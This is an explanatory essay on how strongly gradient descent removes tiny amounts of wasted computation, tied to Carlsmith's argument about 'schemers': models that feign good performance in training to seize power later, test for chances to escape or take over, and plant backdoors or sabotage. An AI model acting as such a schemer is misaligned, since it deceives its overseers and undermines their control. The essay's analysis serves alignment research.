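# How strongly gradient descent removes small amounts of wasted computation from neural networks

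## The argument from extra computation and what counts as waste

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, such as large language models. It changes a network's numerical settings in small steps, each in a direction that improves the network's output on a sample of training data. It has no separate stage for removing useless computation, which can disappear only through the same small steps that built the useful parts.

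AI safety researchers took an interest in how strongly gradient descent removes wasted computation because some of them argue that a trained AI system is unlikely to be deceiving its developers. They reason that deception takes extra computation, which training would remove. The extra computation is very small, perhaps a thousandth of the network's total, so the argument works only if gradient descent acts on inefficiencies of that size.

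### Training, circuits and ablation

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored values called weights (or parameters), adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, which is a running list of numbers at each position, and later layers read from it.

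Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats per token. A model with a loss of 2 nats gives the correct token a probability of about 13.53%, averaged as a geometric mean. Lowering the loss by 0.001 nats raises that probability by about 0.1% of its value, to about 13.55%.

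For each weight, the gradient records how steeply the loss would change if that weight changed a little. Training then applies the rule

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

to all the weights at once, many thousands of times over. Developers estimate the gradient on a small random batch of data at each step, which is why the method bears the name stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The name also serves loosely for variants such as AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Under the plain rule a weight with a gradient of zero stays where it is, however useless the computation it belongs to.

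Language models usually go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, they predict the next token across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, they produce whole answers or carry out tasks, and a grader or an automatic test gives the result a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

To work out what a trained network's weights do, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. They usually test a component by ablation, which means deleting or overwriting its output and seeing what changes. If the loss stays the same, this suggests that the component is useless but doesn't prove it, because another component may take over its work, or it may matter only on inputs that the test left out.

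### Carlsmith's calculation

A schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later for its own goals. It can behave like an honest model on its developers' tests, because passing them serves its plan. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gave a subjective probability of about 25% that baseline methods would produce a schemer, given that training yields a goal-directed system that understands its own situation.

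Much of Carlsmith's worry comes from a counting argument. Many long-term goals would give a model reason to scheme, while few would lead it to perform well in training honestly, so a training process indifferent between them would seem likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith replies that selection can overcome long odds in relatively few steps. If schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by 2^100 to one, a hundred training steps that each halved the remaining possibilities would cancel the advantage. But this requires training to select against scheming to some degree, and the main candidate for the reason it would is the extra computation that scheming uses.

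He distinguishes three sorts of extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It also has to check, often and accurately enough, whether the time has come to escape or take over, while humans may be setting traps for it. Finally, it may choose to sabotage work or plant backdoors while still under human control, which also requires cover stories.

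The calculation counts only the compute spent deciding to do well in training. Carlsmith supposes a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, each step needing the result of the one before. He also assumes that the decision takes at least ten steps, and that the network does nothing towards earning reward until it has finished them. Ten steps in 10,000 is 0.1%, which he treats as the share of compute lost to scheming.

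Carlsmith weighs this against a possible advantage of schemers, which is that they can have simpler goals. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as "honesty", and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the total. A schemer whose goal took almost no parameters to represent would save at most that much, and in practice less, because it needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand its overseers. Comparing 0.1% extra computation with a 0.0001% saving in parameters suggests that efficiency counts against schemers on balance. Carlsmith calls the calculation "initial and hazy", and among other gaps, it does not cover a network that schemes in parallel with its useful work.

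Later work supports 10,000 serial steps as an order-of-magnitude figure. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds for one forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, ranging from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) used a slightly different definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* and found no open text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. Both groups count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers. A reasoning step like "good performance now protects my goal" would presumably take many of those, so the 0.1% is only an illustration.

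Carlsmith's larger reservation is that, even if the percentages were right, both differences could easily be "in the noise" compared with factors such as the size of the scratchpad a developer allows or how early training stops. He is less inclined to think so about early training, when a model has little capacity to spare and a long-term plan would use up more of it. Safety researchers still use the underlying idea. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis about what AI systems will want, partly because a reward-seeker needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning.

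### Slack, and two ways for a cost to matter

Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how far training tolerates behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. He likens low slack to a financial firm that dismisses anyone whose profits fall behind, and high slack to one whose staff can drink martinis at lunch so long as they bring in some money now and then. A schemer would earn slightly less reward than it could, which is a strong reason to expect no schemer if slack is low but only a weak one if slack is high. Carlsmith guesses that pretraining has less slack than RL fine-tuning, and that developers could reduce slack by training longer and on more data. He says he cannot make the notion much more precise and that it may mislead.

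Slack is separate from the variety of the training data. In Carlsmith's example, a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins in environments where only the coins are gold. A model whose goal is coins and one whose goal is anything gold behave the same way there, so even strong pressure for reward cannot distinguish them. That pressure can act against a model that delays before picking up the coins, and a schemer's extra reasoning is a delay of this kind.

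Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that extra computation can influence the result of training. It can lower reward, because resources used for scheming are unavailable for the task. (He uses "reward" loosely for whatever signal drives training, including the loss in pretraining.) Or SGD can disfavour a network that uses extra computation, independently of reward. Machine-learning researchers call these preferences inductive biases, meaning whatever leads a learning process to one solution over another apart from the data. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose analysis Carlsmith draws on, suggested to him that the two descriptions are equivalent once the constants are right. Carlsmith was not convinced. He compares the situation to predicting what a house-buyer will choose when the buyer hunts very hard for the cheapest house and also has some poorly understood tastes, and says he would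 look at the prices.

The distinction matters a lot when the amount of waste is very small. If waste counts only through reward, training can act on a waste of 0.1% of compute only if it changes the loss or reward enough to register. An extra criterion could decide between two networks with exactly equal reward, but someone would have to show that SGD has such a criterion and that it depends on the amount of computation.

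### What waste can cost a network

Removing useless computation from a standard transformer does not make it run faster, so there is no gain in speed for training to reward. The number of operations in a forward pass depends on the network's dimensions and the length of the text, not on the values of the weights. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026), for example, calculates training compute using only the number of parameters outside the embedding table, the number of training tokens, the number of layers, their width and the length of the sequences. On ordinary hardware, multiplying by a weight of zero takes as long as multiplying by any other weight. If training removed a schemer's instrumental reasoning entirely, the network would still perform the same number of multiplications per token, though some would now be by zero.

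A few designs depart from this. Standard transformers spread their operations evenly over the tokens. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how many tokens each layer can process, and the network learns which ones to choose. The total computation remains fixed, so skipping one token makes room for another. Depth-recurrent transformers run the same layers repeatedly and can stop early. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examines a model in which the median token had settled by the sixth loop. A rule that stopped each token once it had settled matched the quality of eight loops with an average of 4.94. Even in such a model, saving time improves the training score only if the developers include time in the score.

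Wasted computation therefore needs to be defined in terms of training loss rather than speed. It is computation that could be removed or repurposed while training loss stays the same or falls. Such waste can still harm a network in three ways.

Extra computation can displace useful work. A layer has a fixed number of neurons and attention heads, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a circuit for instrumental reasoning may take up room that another circuit could have used to lower the loss. Carlsmith's 0.1% is a penalty of this kind. How much it matters depends on how scarce the room is. An overparameterized network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, so many different weight settings give it the same loss, and a useless circuit there may displace nothing. Carlsmith passes on a remark by Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Gemma calculation, that current models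 do not fit their training data. Spare room should therefore be of some use to them, though perhaps very little.

Wasted computation can also interfere with useful signals, because every component adds its output to the shared residual stream. Training could remove this interference by shrinking a wasteful circuit's output, which would leave the rest of the circuit's computation in place.

Finally, a useless circuit enlarges the weights. Most large training runs use weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step unless the gradient restores it. This is an explicit extra criterion in Carlsmith's sense. But the penalty depends on the size of the weights, so it would only slightly penalize a long chain of reasoning that used small weights.

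Reasoning that a model writes out is different, because its length varies. Many models produce a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before answering, and each token takes another forward pass. A hundred wasted tokens take a hundred extra passes, which a developer can measure and penalise. In a transformer, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the results of late layers can reach early layers only through written tokens, so a long enough serial computation has to appear in the text. Ten elementary steps fit easily into one forward pass, but a careful assessment of whether an apparent chance to escape is a trap might not. Sheffield and colleagues observe that developers have been adding serial computation mainly through written reasoning, while the depth of open models has grown slowly. Looped transformers and models that reason in internal states instead of words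 could change that.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how small an inefficiency training can remove is mostly indirect. Theory predicts how strongly the gradient acts on a computation that doesn't reduce the loss. Theory and measurement together also give the size of the gradient noise, which is the difference between the gradient on one batch and the average gradient over all the data. A weak effect has to act despite this noise. These results can show how large an effect to expect, but only under assumptions that a large training run may not meet. Experiments on small networks can check the predictions, because on a simple arithmetic task researchers know exactly which computation is useless and can track it through training. The findings may not carry over to large models, though, because the networks are much smaller and researchers often train them far longer relative to the difficulty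 of the task.

Researchers can look for wasted computation in trained language models. By following a circuit across successive training checkpoints, they can find out whether it becomes vestigial, meaning that it persists after it stops being useful. Ablation can reveal redundant circuits, whose work another part of the network also does or can take over. Neither finding proves waste, since a backup may be useful on inputs that nobody tested, but if such circuits were widespread, that would be evidence against the idea that training removes every small inefficiency.

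Other researchers plant an unwanted behaviour and then continue training. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) discusses the limits of this method for sleeper agents, models that learn deception directly from demonstrations and show it when a trigger appears. Such experiments test whether later training removes an existing deceptive policy, but not whether ordinary training would produce one. More direct evidence about slack comes from measuring how far large models are from convergence, the point at which further training no longer lowers the loss, when their training stops. If much larger improvements are still available at the end of a run, training has probably not made all the very small ones. For written reasoning, researchers can count the tokens and see how the number changes with the reward.

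## Theory of the gradient on a computation that earns nothing

Suppose one component of a network does nothing to lower the loss. We can study how training affects it by multiplying its output by an adjustable gain g before adding it to the residual stream. The network is unchanged at g = 1, and the component has no effect at g = 0. Real networks have no separate gain for each component, but training can produce the same effect by scaling the component's output weights.

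The gradient on the gain is

dL/dg = average over the data of (∂L/∂r · c)

where c is the component's output, r is the residual stream at the point where c joins it, and ∂L/∂r gives the rate at which the loss L changes as each number in the residual stream changes. The formula has no term for the number of operations that went into c. A long chain of reasoning and a single multiplication have the same gradient on their gains if they add the same numbers to the residual stream. So plain gradient descent can act on waste only through its effect on the loss, which may be nothing at all, a slight disturbance of the output, or the loss of room for something better.

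### No effect on the output

A component has no effect when no later layer reads the part of the residual stream it writes to. The loss is then the same for every value of g, so the gradient on g is zero. The weights inside the component can affect the loss only through the same output, so their gradients are also zero, and gradient descent leaves the whole computation unchanged.

Gradient descent can also leave duplicated work in place. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, outputs (a + b)x and is trained to output x, which either weight could do alone. If x² averages 1, the loss is ½(a + b − 1)², and the gradient is a + b − 1 for both weights. Every step therefore changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A network that starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 ends at a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, where the output is correct. It stays there because both gradients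 are zero, even though a = 1 and b = 0 would give the same output using only one weight. Training on random batches doesn't change this, since every example gives the two weights the same gradient.

Ablation would be misleading for this network. Deleting b leaves an output of 0.7x and raises the loss, so b looks necessary. It is superfluous only because training could shift its contribution to a.

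In a real network each copy would have input weights and output weights, so a closer model makes each copy the product of two weights. If the two weights in a product start out equal, every training step multiplies both copies by the same factor, and their ratio stays fixed instead of their difference. Copies that start at 0.07 and 0.03 again end at 0.7 and 0.3. In neither version does descent gather the work into one copy. (Weight decay, which these examples leave out, can change that.)

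### A small harmful disturbance

Now suppose that the component adds a disturbance n to the output, which already has some error e from other causes. With squared error as the loss, the average is

average of (e + gn)² = average of e² + 2g × average of en + g² × average of n²

If the disturbance is uncorrelated with the other errors, the middle term is zero and the extra loss is dg², where d is the extra loss at g = 1. The gradient of the extra loss with respect to g is 2dg. A language model's loss has a different formula, but it behaves in much the same way for small disturbances.

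Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the gain by 1 − 2ηd, where η is the learning rate. After about 1/(2ηd) steps, the gain has fallen to 37% of its starting value, and the harm, which is proportional to the square of the gain, to about 14%. A realistic learning rate is 0.0001, the peak value that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At that rate, a disturbance that adds 0.01 nats to the loss would take 500,000 steps to fade this much, and one that adds a hundredth as much would take 50 million.

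The exact time depends on how the network stores the component. If the squares of its output weights add up to S, the time becomes S/(2ηd), so a disturbance that comes from small weights fades faster. If training shrinks the input weights too, the disturbance fades faster at first and more slowly later. With two equal factors, the gain after t steps is about 1/(1 + 4ηdt), and reaching 1% takes roughly eleven times as long as with a single factor.

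As the output shrinks, training also changes the rest of the component less, because the gradients on its earlier weights all have a factor of g and shrink with the disturbance.

Zero correlation is a special case. If n correlates with e even slightly, the loss is lowest at a gain other than zero. Training will then keep a little of the component, or reverse its sign, to cancel some of the other errors, so a computation that began as pure waste can become slightly useful.

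Chinchilla's developers trained it with AdamW, which changes the calculation. AdamW divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient over recent steps. If the gradient were steady and noise-free, this ratio would be close to 1, and the weight would move by about one learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the gain would fall from 1 to about 0 in 10,000 steps, whether the disturbance raised the loss by 0.01 nats or by a millionth of a nat.

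The gradient varies from batch to batch. If its standard deviation s is much larger than its average, s sets AdamW's divisor, and the fading time becomes about s/(2ηd). The fading time under AdamW therefore depends on the size of the harm relative to the noise. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, suggest that Adam, the method AdamW modifies, may zigzag along the path of ordinary gradient descent, at an effective learning rate that depends on noise, momentum and batch size. AdamW can greatly speed up the removal of a small harm, but it cannot create a preference where there was none, because two copies with identical gradients receive identical rescaled steps and a gradient of exactly zero stays zero.

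### Capacity that could do something better

Displaced capacity produces a gradient only if the first small step from the component's present use toward a better one already reduces the loss. The gradient measures only the effect of slight changes to the weights, so a large improvement that requires a bigger change does not affect it.

An idle neuron with input weight u and output weight v could add a missing signal to the output, which would lower the loss by Δ nats if added in full. If the remaining loss is Δ(1 − uv)², setting both weights to 1 eliminates it. But each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so neither moves if both are zero. If both are small and equal, each step with learning rate η multiplies them by about 1 + 2ηΔ, so they grow slowly when Δ is small.

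Gradient descent recruits a neuron more easily when the neuron is already active for some other reason. The gradient on its output weight is proportional to the average product of the neuron's activity and the remaining error, so any correlation between the two will start to make the neuron useful, even from v = 0. Large networks have many components and many remaining errors, so chance correlations are probably common, though most will be weak.

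A component that already does something useful is harder to convert to a better use. Suppose the loss is 2.00 nats now and would be 1.98 with the component in that better use, but 2.05 halfway between, because later layers would receive a mixture of two signals. Near the starting point, the gradient pushes the component back towards its present use. Descent without noise will not cross this barrier, so the loss will stay 0.02 nats higher than it could be.

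This matters for the schemer in Carlsmith's calculation, whose good performance depends on its instrumental reasoning. Turning down the gain on that reasoning would make the network perform worse, so the gradient on the gain favours keeping the reasoning. The network can save computation only once it has another route to the same good behaviour, and training has to build that route while the network still relies on the old one. Once both exist, they resemble the copies a and b, except that the direct route finishes about ten steps earlier. Any pressure towards the direct route has to come from the benefit of saving those ten steps.

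### Sets of equal loss

The two-copies network fits its data perfectly whenever a + b = 1. These settings form a line through (0.7, 0.3) and (1, 0), and the weights could move along it from the duplicated solution to the one that uses a single copy without raising the loss. In overparameterized networks, which have many more dimensions, settings of equal loss likewise tend to form large surfaces instead of isolated points. A single surface can connect networks that waste a lot of computation to others that waste very little.

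Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, studied descent near such a surface when the loss on it is zero. Close to the surface, descent moves towards it. The gradient vanishes on the surface, so descent without noise stops at the point where it arrives. That point depends on where training started and the path it took, and training does not then move to nearby points that use less computation.

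Noise can keep the weights moving along the surface. Shalova and colleagues proved that, in the limit of small learning rates, some kinds of noise make the weights drift steadily, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The noise from random batches produced no such drift on either of the two timescales they analysed, because every batch has a gradient of zero once the network fits every example. Language models never fit every example, since text can't be predicted perfectly, so their gradients still differ between batches and the theorem does not settle how they behave. It does show that training may not find a solution that wastes less computation, even when the weights could reach it without increasing the loss.

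### The price of a thousandth of the parameters

If displaced capacity matters only through the loss, the next thing to know is how much loss a small amount of it costs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a finite amount of training.

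The published constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the data points from a graph and found that the original fit did not match them. The procedure that fitted the curve had stopped before it converged, and the paper had also rounded the constants too coarsely. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

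For N = 70 billion, the size term is about 0.0815 nats. Losing 0.1% of the parameters raises it by about 0.035%, or 0.000028 nats per token. The model's probability for the correct token would fall by less than 0.003% of its value. By the same formula, Chinchilla could make up the difference by training on about 0.1% more text, or roughly 1.4 billion tokens.

Other fits to the same training runs give almost the same estimate of the loss that wasted parameters add. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found A = 477.82 and α = 0.3473. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the constants barely changed across three ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters. Liu and Gore argue that α should be exactly one third, and they fitted A with α fixed at that value to the Chinchilla runs and to a separate set called Farseer. They also derived A for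 Pythia, a family of open models, from separate fits for width and depth. The estimate changes much more when the training data change. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the formula to models trained on program code and found a size term that shrinks much faster as models grow.

| Fit | Size term at 70 billion parameters (nats) | Cost of losing 0.1% (millionths of a nat) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded constants | 0.085 | 29 |
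| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.082 | 28 |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 0.082 | 28 |
| Liu and Gore, Chinchilla runs | 0.091 | 30 |
| Liu and Gore, Farseer runs | 0.080 | 27 |
| Liu and Gore, Pythia models | 0.135 | 45 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.003 | 1.4 |

These estimated changes in loss are calculated from the slopes of smooth curves, and nobody has measured a difference this small between two trained models. The largest Chinchilla-style models in the original fit had about 16 billion parameters, so applying the formula to 70 billion is already an extrapolation. The formula is also approximate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that more flexible statistical methods fit the Chinchilla data better, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula with lower errors in most of its comparisons. Even good forecasts of loss have errors much larger than the changes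 estimated here. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model page from an open training project, reports a pre-registered forecast that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model. On a loss of 2 nats, 0.2% is 4,000 millionths of a nat, more than a hundred times the estimated effect of 0.1% of the parameters.

The curves also compare networks that trained at different sizes from the start, so each could learn to use the parameters it had. They therefore suit the case of a circuit that takes up parameters throughout training. Suddenly deleting a random 0.1% of a finished network is a different case, and could hurt performance more than the curves suggest. A wasteful circuit could hurt performance less than they suggest if the network would hardly have used its parameters anyway.

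Plain gradient descent would barely act on an effect this small. If the harm or unrealized benefit d is 28 millionths of a nat and the learning rate η is 0.0001, the time 1/(2ηd) is about 180 million steps. Chinchilla's whole training run, at 1.5 to 3 million tokens per step, took fewer than a million steps. AdamW could greatly reduce the 180 million, by an amount that depends on the noise.

### Parameters and serial steps

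Carlsmith's 0.1% was a share of serial steps. Parameters are an imperfect proxy for those, because a network can gain parameters by becoming wider as well as deeper. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) describes width as adding capacity within each layer and depth as adding successive processing steps. A circuit that runs alongside useful work takes up some width in a few layers. Carlsmith assumes that the reasoning must finish before any useful work begins, in which case it takes up depth, because everything else in the layers it passes through is idle.

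Liu and Gore fitted width and depth separately, with a loss term inversely proportional to each. For the Chinchilla runs, the depth term is 2.98 divided by the number of layers. In a model with 80 layers, losing 0.1% of the depth, or about a twelfth of one layer, would raise the loss by 37 millionths of a nat. Their Pythia constants give an increase of 91 millionths, but they describe the width and depth results for Pythia as less conclusive because the models span a limited range of sizes. Both increases are somewhat larger than the one for parameters, but still tiny.

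The comparison is less certain because of how depth lowers the loss. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer of a small Pythia model rotated the residual stream. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made small changes of similar size, and deeper models made smaller changes per layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers probably do similar work and average out one another's errors, and that relatively little of the depth goes to long chains in which each step needs the one before. If so, losing a few serial steps at the start would usually make the average slightly worse rather than break a chain.

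Comparisons between model shapes also suggest that networks usually have enough serial steps. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) report that a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The difference in parameters explains only about 0.005 nats of that gap, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. The extra 32 layers therefore apparently made the model worse, though this is a single comparison and very deep networks can be difficult to train for other reasons.

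These figures are averages over ordinary text, where most tokens need little serial computation. A few tokens, such as the answer to a hard sum that the model must compute in one forward pass, may need nearly every layer in sequence. If one token in a thousand depended on the lost steps and its loss rose by 0.1 nats, the average loss would rise by 100 millionths of a nat, more than three times the increase attributed to the parameters. Losing the same ten steps would raise the average loss much more in training that concentrates on such problems.

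## Theory and measurement of gradient noise and the smallest loss difference training can resolve

The calculations so far mostly used the average gradient over all the data, which large training runs never compute. Each step uses the gradient on one batch, which differs from the average by the gradient noise. Carlsmith worried that the disadvantage of scheming might be "in the noise", so it matters how large the noise is and what effects it can obscure.

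### The gradient noise scale

Let G be the average gradient and |G|² its squared length, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. The gradient on a single example differs from G. If Σ is the covariance matrix of these differences, then tr(Σ), the sum of its diagonal entries, is their total variance over all the weights. Averaging over a batch of B independent examples divides the variance by B, so

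average squared length of a batch gradient = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

The first term is signal and the second is noise. They are equal when the batch size B is tr(Σ)/|G|², which is called the gradient noise scale. Language-model researchers usually count it in tokens. If the noise scale is a million tokens, a batch of 100,000 tokens has ten times as much noise as signal, and a batch of ten million tokens has a tenth as much noise as signal.

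The noise scale also shows how much a larger batch helps. Suppose that the loss curves equally in every direction, with curvature h. A step of size ε along the batch gradient then changes the loss, on average, by

−ε|G|² + ½ε²h(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B)

With the best step size ε, the loss falls by |G|²/(2h) divided by (1 + noise scale/B), where B is the batch size. A batch equal to the noise scale gives half the improvement of a noiseless gradient, and making the batch much larger gains little.

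The noise scale can be estimated from gradients at just two batch sizes. Large training runs split each batch among many processors, so they already produce a gradient for each share and one for the whole batch. Putting the squared gradient length at each batch size into the first equation gives two equations, which can be solved for |G|² and tr(Σ).

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 433 training runs, on models with 11 million to 1 billion parameters. Of these runs, 178 trained language models on 20 billion tokens of web text, and the rest trained models to classify or generate images. The noise scale of the language models rose during training and reached about a million tokens. Models of different sizes had similar noise scales at equal loss, and larger models reached higher noise scales mainly because they reached lower losses. However, the measured noise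 scale depends on the training settings. Raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed it by nearly a factor of ten, and only well-tuned runs gave consistent values.

The noise scale is a less reliable guide to the critical batch size, at which extra data stops helping. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on two open language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. They continued training from saved checkpoints with various batch sizes and looked for the largest one that did not noticeably raise the loss. It levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens, while the noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller. Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale was too low for language models, but by much less, and they point out that the two groups define the critical batch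 size differently. The derivation of the critical batch size from the noise scale assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in all directions, neither of which holds for a language model trained with AdamW.

The noise scale is also hard to apply to wasted computation because it combines all the weights, so the strongest gradients dominate it. A component that does very little harm has a weak gradient, and the ratio of that gradient's variance to its squared average may be thousands of times larger than the network's.

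### Differences between finished runs

A small loss difference can be "in the noise" in three ways. Researchers may be unable to detect it by comparing two training runs. The training data may contain too little information to determine which version of the network is better. Or the data may contain enough information, but the weights fluctuate too much to settle on the better version. Only the last two affect what training produces.

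Loss curves measure very small differences poorly, because two runs with identical settings end with different losses if their random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the data, differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. Varying only the initial weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072, so either source alone produces most of the variation. Each estimate comes from five runs. For a 124-million-parameter model, the ratios in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) imply that the losses of runs with different seeds differed by 0.011 to 0.016 nats, averaged over training.

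These variations are several hundred times the loss increase of 28 millionths of a nat that the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts for a model with 0.1% fewer parameters. With a standard deviation of 0.0082, a researcher would need about 150,000 runs of each version to reduce the standard error of the comparison to 30 millionths. Larger models trained on more data may vary less. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was relatively stable across eight 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, although their benchmark scores varied greatly. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared fifty runs at five sizes up to 410 million parameters and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language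 Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. They found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

Dividing each training run's reducible loss by its own final value can remove much of the variation between seeds. Reducible loss is the part that a larger model or more data would still remove. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters, using five seeds to estimate how much the reducible loss varied at each size. Late in training, the rescaled curves of different-sized models agreed more closely than the original curves of one model with different seeds. Much of the random variation persists along a single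 run, so dividing by the final value cancels that part.

The gradient measures how small changes to one network's weights would change its loss on a given batch. It does not compare finished runs, so most of the variation between seeds does not affect it.

### Information in the accumulated gradients

Suppose we compare two versions of a network on the same tokens. One version has a lower loss by d nats on average, but the difference varies from token to token with standard deviation s. Over n independent tokens, the standard error of the average difference is s/√n. It equals d when

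n = (s/d)²

This is the noise scale for a single comparison, the variance divided by the squared average. Halving the difference quadruples the number of tokens needed. If the difference is exactly zero, as it was for the two interchangeable copies a and b, no number of tokens is enough.

For d = 0.00003 nats, the result depends heavily on s, which we have to assume. If s is 0.1, the calculation gives about 11 million tokens. This value means that the change typically moves the loss on a token by about a tenth of a nat in either direction, although nearly all of these movements cancel. It is probably high for a component that matters so little.

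One of Merrill and colleagues' OLMo 1B runs trained on 608 billion tokens in batches of 4.2 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens). The table compares one batch with the whole run for a loss difference of 0.00003 nats.

| Assumed spread s (nats) | Tokens needed | Size of the difference in one batch (standard errors) | Size in the whole run (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110,000 | 6.1 | 2,300 |
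| 0.1 | 11 million | 0.61 | 230 |
| 1 | 1.1 billion | 0.06 | 23 |

A single batch may easily favour the wrong version, but the whole run contains far more data than the comparison needs. Correlations between neighbouring tokens weaken this result somewhat. Even if they reduced the effective number of tokens a hundredfold, the difference in the last row would still be more than two standard errors.

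Gradient descent cannot use all of this information, because it follows only the local slope and misses better versions beyond a barrier. The slope also weakens as training removes a harmful component. In the earlier example of a disturbance with gain g, the average slope is 2dg, but much of the noise comes from the disturbance's chance correlation with other errors and doesn't shrink as g falls, so at a tenth of the original gain, detecting the slope takes a hundred times as many tokens. The rest of the network also changes during training, so early gradients may be a poor guide to what would help later.

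### Settling on a small difference

Even when the slope points the right way on average, the noise keeps moving the weights. Take a single weight w with loss ½hw², so that its best value is zero and h is the curvature. Each step changes it to

new w = w − η(hw + noise)

where η is the learning rate and the noise has variance σ²/B. Here σ is the standard deviation of the slope from token to token. Let V be the variance of w once its fluctuations have stopped growing or shrinking. One more step must leave V unchanged, so

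V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²/B

For small steps this gives V = ησ²/(2hB). The average extra loss is ½hV, or

excess loss per direction = ησ²/(4B)

The curvature cancels. In a steep direction the weight moves about less, but each deviation costs more.

This calculation applies to the harmful component because its extra loss, dg², is quadratic in its gain g, with curvature 2d. The variance of the gain is the excess loss divided by d. The gain settles close to zero if d is much larger than the excess loss, but if d is much smaller, the gain varies over a range wider than the distance from zero to one, and training effectively doesn't favor removing the component over keeping it. The excess loss per direction is therefore roughly the smallest loss difference that training can resolve.

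With plain SGD, this limit is so low that it hardly matters. It is about 6 trillionths of a nat for a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch of 4.2 million tokens and σ = 1. The obstacle is that the component would fade too slowly, taking well over a hundred million steps.

Under AdamW, a disturbance fades much faster than under plain gradient descent, but the weight also fluctuates more. AdamW divides its updates by about σ/√B when noise dominates, which raises the excess loss to ησ/(4√B), or 12 billionths of a nat. A disturbance that adds 30 millionths of a nat to the loss would then fade to 37% of its initial strength in about 80,000 steps, or around 10,000 if σ = 0.1. The OLMo run had about 145,000 steps. This estimate is much more favourable to removing waste than the one for plain descent, but it assumes that one weight controls the whole component. A neuron that writes to 2,000 entries of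 the residual stream has 2,000 output weights. If the noise in each is independent and equally large, the combined excess loss at σ = 1 is about 24 millionths of a nat, almost as much as the disturbance itself adds.

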